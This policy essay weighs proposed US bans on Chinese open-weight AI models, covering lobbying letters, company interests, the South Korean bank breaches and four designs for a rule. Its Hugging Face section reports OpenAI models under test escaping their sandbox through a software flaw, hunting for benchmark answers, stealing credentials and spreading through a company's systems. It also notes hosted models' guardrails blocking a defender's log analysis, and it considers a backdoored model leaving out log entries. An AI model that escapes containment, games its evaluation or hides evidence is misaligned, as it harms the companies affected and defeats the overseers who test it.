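Start-ups and large technology companies both appealed to the administration in July 2026, after reports that it might ban Chinese models. The Little Tech Association, a new start-up group, sent letters on 22 July on behalf of almost 200 companies, including the investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton (HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*). The letters went to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios. The association's director, Harry Godfrey, asked for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". In response, a White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation" (The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*).

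The start-ups' argument was mostly about cost. One founder, Suhail Doshi, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" after a ban. That seems exaggerated, since older American open-weight models would remain and most products could move to a hosted American model at a higher price. The letter cites more modest evidence, a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models, whether Chinese or not.

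That survey is hard to reconcile with the letter from Senator Cotton's office, which cites an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese models. If fewer than half use open-weight models at all, the 80 percent figure is unlikely to be right unless many start-ups use Chinese models through hosted services or the two figures describe very different groups. Both sides have reasons to prefer a high number, since start-ups want to show how much a ban would hurt and critics of China want to show how far its models have spread.

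The larger companies published their letter two days later. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists the original 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) shows that more than 250 organisations had signed by August, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. The signatories say open weights increase competition and let customers control their own data. They admit that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

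The letter defends open weights in general and never mentions China, so it doesn't address whether a buyer should trust a developer that Beijing can pressure. It also compares open weights with open-source software, where many people can look for flaws. That comparison is too generous, because nobody can read weights the way engineers read source code.

### What the participants stand to gain

Nearly everyone in this debate has an interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open-weight models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the servers. Hugging Face distributes the models. Y Combinator's start-ups save money by using them. DoorDash signed the larger companies' letter while the House committees were investigating its use of Chinese models. Schnapper-Casteras is a partner and general counsel at a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

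Companies that sell closed models would gain from a ban. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that the two companies shared a sceptical position on open-weight models. It also reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, thinks closer scrutiny of open models could become "regulatory capture", in which rules meant to improve safety protect the largest companies. According to Uren, one person close to the administration told Axios that leading labs or their allies lobbied for a ban every three to five months. That person did not name the labs.

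OpenAI's position then became less clear. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban, according to Fortune (2026). Brockman had given $26 million to a pro-Trump political group, so the administration had some reason to listen to him. OpenAI later signed the larger companies' letter.

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing against cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He admitted that such a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition". Amodei wants stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory safety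 tests for all sufficiently capable models.

He disputes the larger companies' claim that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology, a capable model might help an attacker quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years.

Anthropic would benefit from all three of its proposals. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors, action on distillation protects its models from copying, and a large company can afford safety tests more easily than a small one. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls the position defensible in principle but notes how well it suits a lab with plenty of money. Amodei's argument against a ban deserves more weight than his argument for these three measures, because a ban would have helped his company.

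Just Security suspects that Anthropic wants to use unproven distillation allegations to exclude Chinese models indirectly. Amodei doesn't propose that in his post, but he calls for "policy interventions" against distillation without saying which ones, so he doesn't rule out sanctions that would make the models harder to use.

### Hugging Face and the OpenAI models

In July 2026 an American company used a Chinese model to investigate an attack by American models. According to OpenAI (2026), the attacking models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, and had reduced their tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The models had no direct internet access, so they found and exploited an unknown flaw in the software that the test environment used to download packages. They then guessed that Hugging Face might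 hold the answers to the test.

The attackers used a malicious dataset to run their code on one of Hugging Face's servers, then stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the guardrails of two American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, blocked the analysis of the logs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days with GLM-5.2 running on the company's own hardware.

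A blanket ban on Chinese models wouldn't have prevented the break-in, and it would have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to respond. A ban limited to sensitive uses might have had the same effect, depending on whether it counted Hugging Face's security work as sensitive. Compulsory tests before release wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the models escaped during a test. Stricter rules on how companies contain models during testing would have been more useful.

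The incident shows the value of having a capable model on one's own servers, but that model need not be Chinese. A good American open-weight model would have served equally well if it had not refused the work. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for trusted defenders doing security work. Such access solves the refusals, but the customer still has to send its logs, and any passwords in them, to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a suitable model checked and ready before an attack. It also says the incident is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

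The discussion of this case has mostly missed one argument for origin rules, which is that Hugging Face didn't know who the attacker was when it chose GLM-5.2. OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the attack only on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face published its account. If the attacker had been a Chinese intelligence agency, a backdoored Chinese model could have left important log entries out of its analysis. Running the model on Hugging Face's own hardware would have kept the logs private but would not have prevented such omissions. The best protection would have been for a person, or a second model from another developer, to check samples of the raw log.

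### The South Korean breaches

The attacks on South Korean financial firms came to light on 30 September 2026. A week later, they were known to have affected at least 68,000 people at seven institutions, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) put the count at 16 firms and about 100,000 exposed records by 14 October. Shinhan Bank said the attack had affected about 25,000 of its customers, compared with 119 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank. Some of the stolen records included people's incomes and loan limits.

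The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source tool from China that companies can use to test their own defences. It can automatically scan for weaknesses and work out how to exploit them (Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). CrowdStrike found and analysed a server in Hong Kong that the attacker had used (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). The attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, but also used GLM-5.3 and an American model, Grok 4.6. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) says the attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude Code can run other companies' models, so this doesn't necessarily mean the attacker used an Anthropic model.

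CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker behind the South Korean bank breaches speaks Chinese and wanted money. In one session, someone asked for a CV for a 26-year-old who had studied in Guangdong, and AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) uses those details to describe a possible suspect. CrowdStrike could not confirm that person's link to the attacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*). No public evidence suggests that the Chinese state ordered the attacks or that DeepSeek knew about them.

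The House chairmen call South Korea "an early warning", and they are right that cheap, capable models make hacking easier. But barring banks in South Korea or the United States from using Chinese models would not have stopped this attacker, who only needed to use the model themselves. The Entity List did not stop the attacker either. Zhipu had been on it for more than a year and a half when the attacker used GLM-5.3. Removing Chinese models altogether might have slowed the attacker down, but the attacker also used Grok, which suggests that an American model could have done at least part of the work.

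A Western ban might still have an indirect effect, because losing Western users would give Chinese developers less reason to publish weights. A product director at Zhipu said in November 2025 that the company had to be open for people to use its models. But developers would still have customers in other countries, and the weights already published would stay in circulation. Developers might also offer their best models only through hosted services. They could then watch for and block criminals, which would reduce misuse, but honest foreign users would have to send their data to China.

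The banks' own defences were a more direct problem. By 8 October regulators had found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed, and they now plan to make chief executives and boards more accountable for security. Fixing these deficiencies protects a bank from attackers whichever AI model they use.

### Four designs for a rule

Governments could choose among several kinds of rule, or combine them.

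| Design | Harmless uses it stops | Dangers it misses | Cost | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket ban on Chinese models | Nearly all ordinary business use, including isolated copies | Hidden derivatives, poisoned models from elsewhere, attackers abroad | High, for every user, plus weaker competition | Good against large clouds, poor against downloads |
| Ban for sensitive uses | Some isolated or low-risk work by agencies and infrastructure operators | Backdoors in other models and harm outside the covered systems | Moderate, for a limited group | Fairly good if suppliers know their models' origin |
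| Mandatory tests for all capable models | Uses of models that fail wrongly or whose developers refuse the tests | Well-hidden backdoors and later changes to the weights | High for developers and testers, low for most users | Good for hosted services, poor for weights published abroad |
| Disclosure of origin | None directly | False labels and buyers who ignore true ones | Low | Moderate, with spot checks |

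A blanket ban does worst in this comparison. It burdens honest companies the most and has almost no effect on criminals abroad. It would reduce the number of American systems exposed to a possible Chinese backdoor, but mostly in places where a backdoor could do little damage.

A ban limited to sensitive uses strikes a better balance because it applies where the possible harm is large, but "sensitive" is hard to define. A rule that covered every computer at a hospital or a water company would include the software that plans staff holidays. A better test is what could happen if the model gave the worst possible answer. The ban should cover a model that controls pumps, but it need not cover one that summarises leave requests. The rule should also allow researchers to study the banned models, or the government will learn less about the risks that concern it.

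Testing is the most suitable of the four for misuse by third parties, since tests can measure how well a model hacks. Just Security reviews several current proposals. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an industry body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. A proposed Great American AI Act would have CAISI manage a network of approved auditors. Amodei says recent industry proposals would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, which would keep the cost down.

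The proposals fit closed models better than open ones. If auditors find a flaw in a closed model after its release, the developer can withdraw the model. Published weights stay available, so auditors have to test open models before publication. They should also measure what a model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. Testing every fine-tuned version would be impossible, but exempting them all would let someone train dangerous new skills into an approved model.

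A test in the United States also can't stop a company in China from publishing a model that failed. American cloud providers would refuse to host it, but a criminal in another country could still download it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and would need Beijing's cooperation. Just Security suggests an international agency, and points out that China already makes developers, foreign or domestic, submit models for approval before offering them to the public there. That screening enforces China's limits on political content, so Beijing would have to add a different kind of test.

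Disclosure is the least restrictive option because it leaves the decision to the buyer. Two of the House report's 12 recommendations, the provenance standard and the AI bill of materials, are forms of disclosure. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would take a one-sided approach by promoting American open-weight models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). Buyers would be better informed if the government described the risks of all open-weight models, since derivatives of American models can be poisoned too.

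As Montgomery worries, disclosure alone won't stop a utility that cares only about price from choosing a Chinese model. But a ban on Chinese models in sensitive uses can't work without disclosure. An army contracting officer can keep Qwen out of a weapons system only if the supplier knows that Qwen is in the product and has to say so. The contract could require an inventory of models. That inventory would also help the army find every affected product if someone discovered a backdoor in an American model.
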